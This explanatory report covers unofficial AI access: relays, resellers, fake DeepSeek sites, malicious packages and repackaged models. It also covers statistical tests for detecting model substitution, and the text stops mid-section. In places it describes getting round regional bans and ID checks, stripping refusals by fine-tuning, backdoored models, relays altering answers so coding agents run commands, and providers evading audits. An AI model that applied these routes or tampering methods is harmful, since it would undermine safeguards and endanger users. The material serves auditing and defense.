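# Unofficial AI Access: Resellers, Third-Party Hosts and Repackaged Models

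## Why official AI access runs short and what people use instead

Unofficial AI access means using an AI model through someone other than its developer or authorised sellers. It includes registered firms that run freely downloadable models, resellers who share a pool of accounts among customers, copied websites, and modified model files that strangers publish for download. Some of this is legal and done openly, and some breaks the developer's terms. In every case, customers choose a model by name and have limited means of checking what they are getting.

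### Models, weights and requests

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT or Claude, is a very long list of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which determine how the model turns one piece of text into another. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The developer of a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude, keeps the weights on machines that it or its cloud partners control, so customers can only send in text and get text back. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. Leading Chinese models tend to be open-weight (Hajdari, 2026, *Chinese AI model Kimi K3 halts new signups amid skyrocketing demand*). Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion weights, was the largest open-weight release up to then.

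Few people own a machine that could run a model with 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 5.6 terabytes of memory at 16 bits each. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. At 4 bits, the model needs 1.4 terabytes, but its behaviour changes somewhat. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, to add or remove a skill or manner. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, which transfers some of the ability without copying the weights.

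Most software reaches a model through an API (application programming interface), in practice a web address that accepts requests from programs. A request contains the model's name, the prompt, settings such as the maximum answer length, and a key, which is a secret string that identifies the paying account. The server checks the key, sends the prompt to a machine that holds the model's weights, returns the answer, and bills the account by the token, a fragment of a word. An official endpoint is an address run by the model's developer or an authorised cloud company.

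Encryption protects a request only until it reaches the address the user sent it to, and whoever runs the server there can read the prompt in plain text. The reply usually includes a model name, but the server's operator can set that name to anything.

### Six limits on official access

Computing capacity is the most visible limit. On 10 September 2026 OpenAI stopped taking new subscribers for its $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan because demand for GPT-6 Astra exceeded its computing capacity, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups*. The company's computing power had grown from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025, but this was not enough. OpenAI set 30 September for reopening the plan, with about half the previous usage allowance by dollar value, though Keverenge (2026), in *ChatGPT’s $200 Pro plan is finally coming back*, adds that OpenAI expected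 cheaper models to make up the difference. Moonshot had suspended new Kimi K3 subscriptions in July, according to ABC News' *China's new AI model halts new subscriptions as demand swamps capacity* (2026), and DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, had the same problem in early 2025. The shortage also seems to extend beyond launch weeks. In October, dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026) described Anthropic as struggling to get enough capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

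Price comes next. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic cut the price of its Claude Fable model by 20%, to $8 per million uncached input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, as Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports. At those rates, a coding session in which the model reads two million fresh tokens and writes 200,000 costs $24. Resellers go far below this. Lenhard (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, found a package on one operator's price-comparison site that offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan. That is about 0.13 yuan, or roughly two US cents, per dollar of credit. (Lenhard gives the rate as $0.13 of usage per dollar spent, which looks like a slip of both currency and direction.)

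*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), an audit led from the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, lists payment barriers, price and regional restrictions as reasons people turn to resellers. The sellers it studied between September and December 2025 typically had customers pay an individual through the Chinese services Alipay or WeChat, or pay in dollars, whereas documented channels issue company invoices. A student without a bank card that the developer accepts may value these payment options more than the resellers' discount.

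Regional bans prevent users in China, Russia and Iran from reaching OpenAI's API directly, according to Zhang and colleagues, and Anthropic forbids sales in regions it does not support. In July 2026, Anthropic stepped up its efforts to detect evasion after reports that the Chinese technology groups Ant Group and ByteDance had accessed Claude through overseas entities and cloud services, according to Chang's *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (2026). Brokers were nonetheless selling Claude account tokens to users in China in October, according to IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026).

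Identity checks are newer. Under a privacy policy effective 8 July 2026, Anthropic may ask for a passport or driver's licence and a selfie. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) cites a company spokesperson as saying that the change concerned a small subset of accounts that Anthropic had flagged but not banned. Anthropic's help page *Identity verification on Claude* lists more occasions for a check, including access to "certain capabilities" and routine integrity checks. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reports that several Russian passport holders, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand, said in October that they had lost their accounts after such a check. Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the cause.

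Finally, developers release some models only to selected users. Claude Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, is the same model as Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and customers can get it only through Anthropic's verification programmes (Vonk, 2026, *Claude Fable 5.2 is out*).

What people use instead depends on which limit they face. If the price is too high or the service is full, they can often switch to an open-weight model from another company. But people in a banned region who want Claude in particular have to go through someone else's account.

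### The substitutes

An authorised cloud channel is a large cloud company that sells the model with the developer's agreement. Anthropic's *Claude Fable* page lists Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. Access through these channels is still official, and the developer's regional rules usually apply.

A documented router, such as OpenRouter, offers many models through one account and discloses where it sends each request. A host runs an open-weight model on its own machines and sells access to it. It needs no account with the developer because it has the weights.

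A relay, which Chinese users call a transfer station, forwards requests to a closed model through its own accounts. The trade can look quite ordinary. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* cites an occupant of an office building in Beijing's Haidian District who said that six of its roughly 30 tenants sell access to Claude.

A copied or fake site imitates the developer's page. It may connect users to a relay or a cheaper model, or it may only collect passwords and card numbers. A repackaged download is an open-weight model that someone other than its developer has compressed, retrained, edited or renamed and then republished.

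| Channel | Who holds the account with the model's supplier | Who runs the model | Who can read the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised cloud channel | The user, through the cloud company | The cloud company or the developer | The cloud company, and in some arrangements the developer |
| Documented router | The router, or the user who brings a key | A provider that the router names | The router and that provider |
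| Host of an open-weight model | The user, directly with the host | The host | The host |
| Relay | The relay, or a merchant further up the chain | Supposedly the developer | The relay, any reseller above it, and whoever runs the model |
| Copied or fake site | The site's operator, if an account exists | Unknown, possibly nobody | The site's operator and anyone to whom it forwards the text |
| Repackaged download | Nobody | The user | The user alone, unless the surrounding software sends data out |

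The entry for repackaged downloads covers users who run the file themselves. A host can also load a repackaged model and sell access to it. The customer then has to trust both the host and whoever repackaged the model.

### Telling a documented channel from a shadow API

Routers and relays both forward requests, so the line between them needs a rule. Zhang and colleagues offer one. They call a service a shadow API if it gives indirect access to closed models through an intermediary and gets around the developer's regional limits. It must also sell access on keys or credits that the intermediary issues, and it must leave its upstream route, the chain of companies between the customer and the model, without public documentation. Four of their criteria bear directly on trust:

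- Upstream route: a documented channel publishes it, a shadow API does not.
- Credential source: in a documented channel the user's own key reaches the model's supplier. In a shadow API the key belongs to the intermediary.
- Legal identity: a corporation that anyone can look up, as against, typically, an individual.
- Regional compliance: service in authorised regions only, as against service that bypasses the restrictions.

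The remaining criteria concern business registration, legal documents such as a privacy policy, and the form of payment. On this basis, the audit excludes Azure OpenAI, which is Microsoft's authorised channel, and software that users install themselves to forward requests with their own keys. It also excludes OpenRouter because OpenRouter discloses its routing. A test of credentials alone would have included OpenRouter, since it sells its own credits.

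Zhang and colleagues classified services by their paperwork, not by the quality of the services' answers. This was sensible, because using answers as a criterion would have made a finding that shadow APIs give bad answers true by definition. A shadow API may therefore deliver exactly the model it advertises, while a documented channel may fail to do so. The definition excludes hosts of open-weight models and any reseller that serves only permitted countries, however little that reseller discloses.

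### One request through a relay

A programmer in a restricted region might pay a relay for a key. In the program's settings, the programmer then replaces the model developer's web address with the relay's but leaves the model's official name unchanged. The auditors found shadow APIs by searching published research code for this edit. After the change, the program sends its requests to the relay.

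1. The prompt arrives at the relay, and the encryption ends there. The programmer has to trust the operator not to keep or sell a copy. If the program is a coding agent, the prompt may contain private source code and passwords.
2. The relay's software chooses a destination. Many relays run on OneAPI, a free program that puts many suppliers behind a single interface and handles keys, routing and retries, or on its offshoot NewAPI. The programmer has to trust that the operator has matched the model's name to that model and not to a cheaper one.
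3. The relay replaces the customer's key with one of its own and sends the request on. The account behind that key may come from somebody else: Lenhard describes a supply chain four layers deep, from merchants who source raw accounts down to the developers who buy cheap tokens. The programmer has to trust any further reseller through which the text passes, and has to hope that the account stays open.
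4. The model produces an answer. Here the programmer relies on the AI company just as an official customer does, but also on the relay having left the prompt and the settings alone. The company, for its part, sees the relay's account and not the person who is asking.
5. The answer comes back through the relay, which counts the tokens and charges for them. The programmer has to trust the count and the text. A coding agent may carry out commands that it finds in an answer, so an operator who edits answers can run commands on the customer's machine.

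An official customer trusts one company at all of these points. The relay's customer trusts that company and at least one stranger as well.

### One download of a repackaged model

A user who downloads a repackaged model has to trust whoever modified it before the download. For example, a developer publishes an open-weight model too large for an ordinary workstation. A volunteer quantizes it to 4 bits, perhaps fine-tunes it to refuse fewer requests, and uploads the result to a public repository under a similar name, where a user downloads it and runs it.

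The user has to trust that the volunteer started from the model in the title and made only the changes listed in the description. They also have to trust that the uploader's account is genuine and that nobody has since replaced the file. Loading the file is also risky, because some weight formats can contain code that runs when the file opens. But once the model is running offline, no outsider sees the prompts, so in that respect a download is safer than any of the paid channels.

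A checksum is a short code computed from a file's contents. If it matches, the user has the file that the uploader published, but the uploader may still be dishonest. Comparing the file's checksum with that of the developer's original does not help either, because quantization changes the stored numbers, so the checksums will differ even when the uploader did nothing wrong.

### Wrong model, altered model, tampered traffic

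What can go wrong in these channels comes down to three failures, and each calls for a different kind of check.

The most obvious fraud is charging the customer for one model and answering with a cheaper one. Models respond differently to chosen prompts, so an outsider can look for this by comparing a service's answers with those of known models, a method called fingerprinting. In the CISPA audit, 11 of 24 endpoints failed such a test. Zhang and colleagues use the term "deceptive model claim" only when a service sells one model and its fingerprint matches another. Even then, they leave open whether the operator intended it, and a reseller may have been cheated by its own supplier.

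An altered model is a version of the named model whose weights someone has changed. The change may be undisclosed quantization, fine-tuning that removes refusals, or a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. A seller can legitimately offer a 4-bit copy labelled as such, but misleads buyers by listing it under only the original's name. An altered model can pass for the original in most conversations, and a backdoored model is designed to do so.

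In the remaining kind of failure, the right model answers with its weights intact, but someone along the route reads or changes the traffic. Some changes show up as worse answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash matched its fingerprint at all three relays that the auditors tested in depth, yet its accuracy on medical questions was about 47 percentage points lower than at the official endpoint. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the relays had switched off or sharply cut the model's allowance for reasoning before it answers, which would save money and leave the fingerprint unchanged. They cannot confirm this from outside, and shortened prompts or hidden instructions could also make a genuine model's answers worse. Reading is harder to detect, because an operator who copies every prompt but otherwise forwards it faithfully returns the same answers as the official endpoint would, so no test of the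 answers can reveal the copying.

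## Case histories of users leaving overloaded or closed services

DeepSeek, a Chinese company based in Hangzhou, is the best-documented case of a shortage that sent users to substitutes. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. *DeepSeek Debrief* (Zhou, Kourabi and Patel, 2025) describes R1 as the first publicly released model to match OpenAI's in this behaviour, and its output tokens cost over 90% less. DeepSeek also published the weights under a licence that allowed almost any commercial use (Liu, Qu and Guan, 2025, *Who Can Harness DeepSeek's Massive Traffic?*). When DeepSeek's servers became overloaded, other companies could therefore legally sell access to the same model, and did so openly.

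### DeepSeek runs short of servers

Sources agree that demand for DeepSeek was enormous, but their counts differ widely. Silicon UK's *DeepSeek Ends Promotional API Pricing Amidst Demand Surge* reports 21 million daily users within three weeks of the app's launch, compared with 1.46 million for ChatGPT 20 days after its launch. Sixth Tone's *Seek and Deploy* reports 16 million downloads in 18 days, while Asia Business Daily's *Chinese DeepSeek surpasses 110 million cumulative downloads within one month of launch* reports 110 million by 9 February, with up to 97 million people using the app in a week. The different dates explain part of the gap, and Chinese app stores probably explain the rest, since Zhou and colleagues warn that outside firms track Chinese usage poorly.

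On 27 January DeepSeek paused new registrations. It blamed "large-scale malicious attacks" in a banner on its website, according to CyberScoop's *DeepSeek AI claims services are facing ‘large-scale malicious attacks’* (2025). DeepSeek soon changed the banner to say that people could register but might have to try again. Existing users could log in throughout. *DeepSeek reopens new user sign-ups despite ongoing security concerns* (Landi, 2025) reports that registration seemed to be working normally by 6 February.

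That same day DeepSeek stopped selling API credit. Reuters' *DeepSeek temporarily suspends API service top-ups* (2025) attributes this to a lack of server resources. *DeepSeek Halts API Service* (Ning, 2025) reports that customers could still spend credit they had already bought. Two days later a promotional discount on V3, DeepSeek's ordinary chat model, ended, raising its output price from $0.27 to $1.10 per million tokens by Silicon UK's figures. Credit sales resumed in the last week of February, after nearly three weeks. Even then, a DeepSeek representative told customers that capacity would stay tight in the daytime (The Japan Times, 2025).

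TechTarget (2025) reports that NSFocus, which sells protection against floods of junk traffic, detected three waves of attacks on DeepSeek's API between 25 and 27 January and two on its chat service. The API attacks lasted 35 minutes on average. When DeepSeek moved to a new network address on 28 January, the attackers followed. The attacks could explain a few days of poor service and perhaps the pause in registrations, but not the three weeks without credit sales, which DeepSeek blamed on a shortage of servers.

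### Who hosted R1, and how well

By 2 February, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and the cloud divisions of Huawei and Tencent all offered DeepSeek's models, according to Caixin's *Tech Giants Dash to Include DeepSeek's AI Into Their Offerings* (2025). Baidu, Alibaba and ByteDance joined them within days. Sixth Tone reports that Baidu offered discounts of up to 80% and a two-week free trial. Some customers therefore had a reason to switch even if DeepSeek's own service was working for them.

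Demand also rose at smaller hosts. SiliconFlow, a Chinese company that runs other developers' models, began selling R1 on 1 February and passed its 2025 user-growth target in four days, according to Liu and colleagues. The head of the US chip company Cerebras told Fortune (2025) that "we were crushed with demand" in the ten days after R1's release.

A few individual accounts show people looking for the same model elsewhere. *Ways to Access DeepSeek Reliably* (2025), a blog post, listed two workarounds on 9 February. The first was to reach DeepSeek through a foreign proxy, which brought up a different login page and perhaps a different set of servers. The second was to use Perplexity, an American search company that ran R1 on its own machines, where the blogger had not yet hit an error. In *Ask HN*, a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News, someone asked for another provider because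 DeepSeek was having trouble accepting new accounts.

There is no complete list of hosts. Finadium's *ChinAI* summarises a test by SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmarking organisation, that covered 18 web platforms offering R1. In that test Perplexity, Together AI and Poe, all foreign, did better than Chinese platforms such as SiliconFlow. The Chinese government institute CAICT monitored 11 Chinese platforms, one of which was DeepSeek's own, and published averages in CAICT's *人工智能产业发展研究报告（2025年）* (2025):

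| Average across 11 platforms serving R1 | February 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Calls that succeeded | 87.01% | 99.36% |
| Output speed, tokens per second | 17.86 | 26.76 |
| Wait for the first token, seconds | 3.07 | 1.02 |

In February, about one call in eight failed. Someone chatting can resend a message, but if failures were independent, a program making 20 calls in a row without retries would have finished only about 6% of the time, compared with about 88% at the September rate. A 2,000-token answer took nearly two minutes in February and about 76 seconds in September. CAICT does not break the averages down by platform, so they don't show whether the hosts were more reliable than DeepSeek during the worst weeks.

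Users who switched services could also run into shortages at the new one. Tencent added R1 to the search function of its messaging app WeChat in mid-February, ran short of computing power, and steered people to a separate app, Yuanbao, according to Liu and colleagues. When DeepSeek's own API worked, it could also be faster than other hosts. *DeepSeek R1*, an undated comparison by the small software maker 16x Prompt, measured about 34 tokens per second from DeepSeek's API, 23 from the host Hyperbolic and 16 from Fireworks.

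### How many would have moved anyway

Zhou and colleagues provide the strongest sign of a lasting move. Using data from the router OpenRouter, they found that use of DeepSeek's R1 and V3 on third-party hosts grew nearly twentyfold between R1's release and early July 2025. DeepSeek's own share of its models' traffic fell every month.

But this went on long after DeepSeek had resumed selling credit, so the February shortage can't fully explain it. Zhou and colleagues point to how DeepSeek chose to run its service. A host can process many customers' requests together on the same chips, which lowers the cost per token but makes each customer wait longer. They argue that DeepSeek did this to an extreme degree to keep most of its chips for research. In May its customers waited many seconds for a first token. Microsoft charged two and a half times as much and answered 25 seconds sooner. DeepSeek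 also accepted only 64,000 tokens of text at a time, while the hosts Lambda and Nebius accepted over two and a half times that for the same price. On this account, the shortage continued as slow answers instead of refused payments, and customers who cared about speed left.

I trust the direction of these figures more than their size. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who can switch hosts by editing a line of settings, so they probably switch more readily than people who use DeepSeek's app or pay DeepSeek directly.

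Traffic to DeepSeek's website is even harder to interpret. According to TechRadar's *Exponential growth but for how long*, it peaked at 49 million visits on 28 January and fell to 29.2 million by 31 January. The fall began just after the pause in registrations, so it may reflect people being turned away, but traffic could also have fallen because curious visitors tried the chatbot once and lost interest.

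When DeepSeek suspended credit sales, only customers with money left in their accounts could continue using the service. If customers who had run out moved to other hosts at a much higher rate, the difference would, in principle, be a fair estimate of how much switching the shortage caused. Measuring it would require account records from both DeepSeek and the other hosts. Without those records, the timing of the shortage and the routes to other hosts are known, but not how many people would have switched anyway.

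### Fake sites and malicious packages

Mass registration of counterfeit DeepSeek domains began on 26 January, within a week of R1's release, according to ChainCatcher's *Warning*, which relays a Hong Kong newspaper's account of a cybersecurity report. DeepSeek paused sign-ups the next day, so the fraudsters were at first exploiting the model's fame, and the shortage helped them later.

The report counted 2,650 counterfeit sites, but many were probably just registered domain names. SecurityWeek's *Fake DeepSeek Sites Used for Credential Phishing, Crypto Theft, Scams* reports that Dominic Alvieri, a researcher who tracked the sites, saw well over 50 active ones and more than a thousand domains that seemed to be in preparation.

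Some of the active sites targeted people who were trying to access DeepSeek. They imitated the login page to collect passwords, offered downloads of a supposed DeepSeek app, or advertised a misspelled API "Plateform". Others used DeepSeek's name for scams unrelated to access. The security firm Cyble found a site, registered on 29 January, that offered pre-IPO shares in DeepSeek, although no IPO had been announced. Other sites emptied the cryptocurrency wallets of visitors who scanned a code.

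*Surge in Phishing Scams Exploiting DeepSeek AI Tool* (2025), an entry in the OECD's register of AI incidents, describes users who lost money to fake sites and apps, paying for services that were malicious or did not exist. DeepSeek had warned of this on 6 February, the day it stopped selling credit. Ning reports that the company said it had accounts on only three social networks and that its official site and app contained nothing to buy. A user who had just found the top-up button greyed out would have been an easy target for a fake site that still took payment.

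The attack on programmers is the most precisely dated of these episodes, because Positive Technologies' *Malicious packages deepseeek and deepseekai published in Python Package Index* (2025) times it to the second. On 29 January, at 15:52 UTC, an account idle since 2023 uploaded a package called deepseeek, with three e's in a row, to the Python Package Index, the public library from which programmers install add-ons for the Python language. Twenty minutes later it uploaded another called deepseekai. Both posed as tools for connecting to DeepSeek. When a user ran either one, it sent the attacker details of the computer and its environment variables, settings where programmers often keep API keys and database passwords.

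Positive Technologies, a security company, reported the packages, and the library's administrators blocked them at 16:21, less than half an hour after the first became available. By then the two had been downloaded 222 times. There were at most 222 victims, and probably far fewer, because the count includes downloads by software that automatically copies the whole library, and because the theft happened only if someone ran the package's command.

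### Smaller models under R1's name

A user who found an honest host could still end up using a model other than R1. Alongside the full model, which has 671 billion weights, DeepSeek released six distilled models with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion. Willison lists four based on Alibaba's Qwen models and two based on Meta's Llama models. All six write out their reasoning in R1's style, but they are different and much weaker models.

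The names were easy to confuse. In the first days after the release, the library of Ollama, a popular program for running models at home, had only distilled versions under the name deepseek-r1. It added the full model soon afterwards. According to Ollama's page, the plain command for deepseek-r1 loads a distilled model with 8 billion weights, about 1% of the full number. To get R1 itself, the user has to add "671b" to the command and have room for a 404-gigabyte file. The page shows 69 million downloads for all sizes together. Given what hardware people own, the great majority must have been distilled models, and some people who judged "R1" on their laptops had never used the full model.

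The same thing happened with online services. In the Hacker News thread, one of the first suggestions for the person who wanted R1 was a link to a distilled model on Groq, an American host. The link included an abbreviation of "distilled", so nobody was cheating, but a newcomer might not know what it meant. Liu and colleagues describe how Chinese hosts were soon advertising the "full version" of R1, which suggests that buyers had learned to ask which version they were getting.

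A seller who charges for an 8-billion-parameter model listed simply as DeepSeek R1 is committing model substitution. Ollama's label is better described as confusing than fraudulent, because its page lists every size and the download is free. It is unclear how many paid services were substituting models in early 2025.

### Regional bans and identity checks

Users cannot wait out a regional ban as they might a shortage. In June 2024, OpenAI emailed developers in China and elsewhere that it would block API traffic from unsupported countries starting on 9 July. Caixin's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024) names China, Iran, North Korea and Russia among these countries. China had never been a supported country, but OpenAI had enforced its restrictions lightly, according to *OpenAI Blocks China, Tests for Human-Level Models, Music Industry Sues AI Startups*,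 and many Chinese developers had built software on its models.

DIGITIMES reports that users in China at the time could buy access to OpenAI's API through Microsoft's Azure cloud or relay requests through servers abroad, which was less stable. Developers who already had overseas servers told Caixin that they saw no immediate effect from the new block. *OpenAI Blocks China and Elsewhere* reports that Microsoft said customers in Hong Kong could keep using OpenAI's models on Azure, and that it published a guide for mainland customers on moving to its Chinese partner 21Vianet.

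The third option for OpenAI's Chinese users was to switch to a Chinese developer. Nearly ten developers announced discounted migration services, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba, Baidu, Other Chinese AI Firms Rush to Fill Gap*. Baidu promised 50 million free tokens plus the equivalent of the customer's OpenAI credit, and Zhipu promised 150 million tokens across two models. The offers show that the companies expected people to move, but not how many did, and I have seen no figures that divide OpenAI's former Chinese customers among the three routes.

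Anthropic already excluded customers located in China. On 5 September 2025, it extended the ban to companies more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in an unsupported region, wherever those companies operated. A Chinese group could therefore no longer qualify by signing up through a subsidiary in, say, Singapore. The 2026 identity checks moved the test from the company to the account holder.

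| From | What the developer checks | Reported ways round it |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | OpenAI: where the request comes from | Servers abroad |
| September 2025 | Anthropic: who owns the customer | Overseas entities and cloud services, in reports from July 2026 |
| July 2026 | Anthropic: who holds the account, in some cases | Brokers selling account tokens in China, in October 2026 |

The reports establish that some demand survived each new rule, but not that each rule in the table caused the evasion listed beside it. Resellers of Claude and other closed models were in business well before the identity checks, since Zhang, Jiang and colleagues were already auditing them in late 2025. The reports also cannot show how much demand disappeared, because stories about evasion don't cover customers who give up and switch to a Chinese model.

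### Shortages in 2026

Capacity limits returned at larger scale in 2026. Moonshot paused new Kimi K3 subscriptions in July, and OpenAI did the same for ChatGPT Pro in September. Customers whom Moonshot turned away could use other hosts, much as with R1, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is closed and had no such hosts.

There seems to be no public count of people who switched services because of either pause. The timing alone is poor evidence that the pauses caused people to switch, because both companies had just released models that drew a lot of attention, which would have made resellers busier in those weeks even if the official services had stayed open.

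Some shortages are neither announced nor reported in newspapers. Zhou and colleagues found that the output speed of Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet fell by 40% within weeks of its launch in May 2025, to just above 45 tokens per second. They attributed the drop to Anthropic serving more customers at once on limited hardware. A customer who leaves in such a case may complain only that the model feels slow.

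### Two precedents: GPT-2 and LLaMA

People found ways around restricted models before there was much of a market in access. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights, but withheld the full version for fear of misuse, somewhat as developers now release certain models only to selected users. That August two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a model of the same size that they had trained by following OpenAI's description, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI released the original in November. The replica's weights were different from GPT-2's, so its users had to take its quality on trust.

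Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers who applied, but about a week later somebody posted a link to them on the message board 4chan. Unlike the substitute for GPT-2, the leaked weights were an exact copy, which anyone with a genuine file could confirm by comparing checksums. The restriction on GPT-2 had held for about six months because an outsider had to pay to train the model again, whereas LLaMA's depended on every approved researcher keeping a file private.

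## Theory: what outputs can reveal about an unseen model

Anyone with a genuine LLaMA file could check the leaked copy against it. A customer of a host or relay has no file, only their prompts and the answers they received. Even the right model can give different answers to the same prompt, because it normally picks each token at random, weighted by probability. The customer therefore has to judge statistically whether the answers could have come from the named model.

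### A formal definition of model substitution

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) frames the problem as a choice between two hypotheses. A distribution π describes the prompts x that the user sends. The named model gives answer y to prompt x with probability P(y|x), and the service gives it with probability Q(y|x). The user can sample from Q but cannot see the model behind it.

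H₀ (honest provider): Q(y|x) = P(y|x) for every prompt x from π

H₁ (substitution): Q(y|x) ≠ P(y|x) for some prompt x from π

The model behind Q might be a smaller one from the same family, a quantized or fine-tuned copy, or an unrelated model. A test of H₀ can wrongly flag an honest provider or miss a real substitution. Statisticians set the false-positive rate in advance, often at 5%, and call the probability of detecting a real substitution the test's power.

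This definition depends only on the answers, so a provider that served a different model with identical answers would count as honest. A provider that ran the right weights behind a hidden instruction, or at the wrong temperature (the setting that controls how randomly tokens are chosen), would count as having substituted the model. The result also holds only for prompts drawn from π, so a service that passes on encyclopedia prompts may still fail on medical ones.

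The auditor also needs samples from P. For an open-weight model, they can rent a machine and run the published weights. For a closed model, the samples must come from an official endpoint, which many relay customers can't reach. Those customers would have to rely on reference answers that someone else had collected.

### The two-sample test

A two-sample test compares a batch of answers from each source and calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference that large. This is difficult with text because there are too many possible answers to compare the frequency of each one. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so 25 prompts with 50-token answers allow more than 10²⁵⁶ combinations of prompt and answer.

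Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, get round this with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of distance between two distributions. It relies on a kernel k, a function that scores how similar two answers are. For a given prompt, let y and y′ be two independent answers from the named model, and z and z′ two from the service. Writing E for the average over many such draws,

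MMD(P, Q) = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

The first two terms measure how much each source's answers resemble one another, and the last measures how much they resemble the other source's. If P and Q are the same, all three averages are equal and the MMD is zero. (Some papers use the name for the square root of this quantity.)

In practice the auditor does the following:

1. Collect the same number of answers from the reference and from the service, using the same prompts and settings.
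2. Estimate the MMD by averaging the kernel over pairs of answers to the same prompt, leaving out each answer's comparison with itself.
3. Pool the answers, shuffle them at random into two new batches, and compute the MMD again. Repeat this many times.
4. Reject H₀ if fewer than 5% of the shuffles give an MMD as large as the original one.

Shuffling the labels "reference" and "service" shows how large the MMD gets when they are assigned at random, so the auditor doesn't need a formula for the distribution of text.

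The choice of kernel determines which differences the test can find. The simplest kernel scores 1 if two answers are identical and 0 otherwise. *AgentProv* (2026) shows, for a test based on models' choice of software tools, that the MMD with this kernel is the sum of squared differences between answer frequencies. Given enough samples, this will detect any difference. But two 50-token passages almost never match exactly, even when they come from the same model, so with a realistic number of samples every score may be zero. A kernel that counts shared substrings also detects any difference with enough samples, but it takes a lot of computation.

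Gao and colleagues chose the Hamming kernel, which counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. It can miss differences in which tokens occur together. Suppose one model answers "AA" or "BB" with equal probability and another answers "AB" or "BA". Each letter is equally common at each position in both cases, so the Hamming MMD is zero although the models never give the same answer. Gao and colleagues accept this limitation because quantization, fine-tuning and similar changes tend to shift token frequencies as well, and in their simulations the Hamming kernel had the most power at ten samples per prompt.

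Other tests require less from the service. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes taking one answer per prompt from the service and, typically, a hundred from a copy of the model on the auditor's machine. The auditor then ranks the service's answer among the local ones by the probability the local model assigns to each. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely. The auditor needs the model's weights, so this test cannot check a relay that sells a closed model.

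### How many queries it takes

Suppose the named model gives answer A to a prompt 80% of the time, and a cheaper substitute gives it 40% of the time. If the service sends a share ε of requests to the substitute and the rest to the named model, it answers A with probability 0.8 − 0.4ε. The auditor sends the prompt n times and raises an alarm if too few of the answers are A.

Let p₀ = 0.8 be the honest rate and p₁ = 0.8 − 0.4ε the actual one. For a one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, the normal approximation gives

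n = [1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the standard normal curve with 5% and 20% of the area above them.

| Share of requests substituted | Chance of answer A | MMD with the exact-match kernel | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 40% | 0.32 | 8 |
| One in four | 70% | 0.02 | 109 |
| One in twenty | 78% | 0.0008 | about 2,500 |

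The numerator falls only from 1.15 to 1.01 between the rows. The denominator is (0.4ε)², so halving the substituted share roughly quadruples the number of queries needed. Random error in an observed frequency shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so detecting a gap half as wide takes four times as many observations. The same holds for longer answers and other kernels, because substituting a share ε of requests multiplies the MMD by ε².

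These figures slightly understate the number of queries needed. The normal approximation is crude for small samples, and an exact calculation for the first row gives ten queries instead of eight. The formula also assumes that the auditor knows the 80% figure. If they have to estimate it from an equal number of reference answers, the one-in-four case takes about 231 queries to each source. The number does not grow with the provider's traffic. *IMMACULATE* (2026) makes this point about random audits in general, where the sample size depends on the share of cheating and the confidence wanted.

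A better prompt can sometimes avoid the inverse-square growth in queries. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) consider substitutes that sometimes give an answer the named model almost never gives, so seeing that answer once is enough to flag a substitution. If a share ε of requests is substituted and the substitute gives the answer with probability q, the auditor needs about ln(1/δ)/(εq) queries, where δ is the acceptable chance of missing the substitution. With q at one half and one request in twenty substituted, 80% power takes about 65 queries instead of 2,500. They look for such answers by asking models for random digits, since each model has its own biases in picking them. The method works only if the named model gives these answers at a rate far below ε, and for close relatives there may be no such answers. The paper proves that any test then needs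 a number of queries that grows with the inverse square of ε.

### What a dishonest provider can do

So far we have assumed that the provider isn't trying to avoid detection. Cai and colleagues describe what a provider who is trying might do, starting with quantization. A quantized copy is cheaper to run, and its answers differ only slightly from the original's. If the copy in the example answered A 78% of the time, the provider could use it for every request and the auditor would again need about 2,500 queries. From this prompt alone, an outsider couldn't tell whether the provider was doing that or sending one request in twenty to a much worse model.

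Random mixing is the strategy already in the table. Cai and colleagues write it as

P_mixed(y|x) = p · P_spec(y|x) + (1 − p) · P_alt(y|x)

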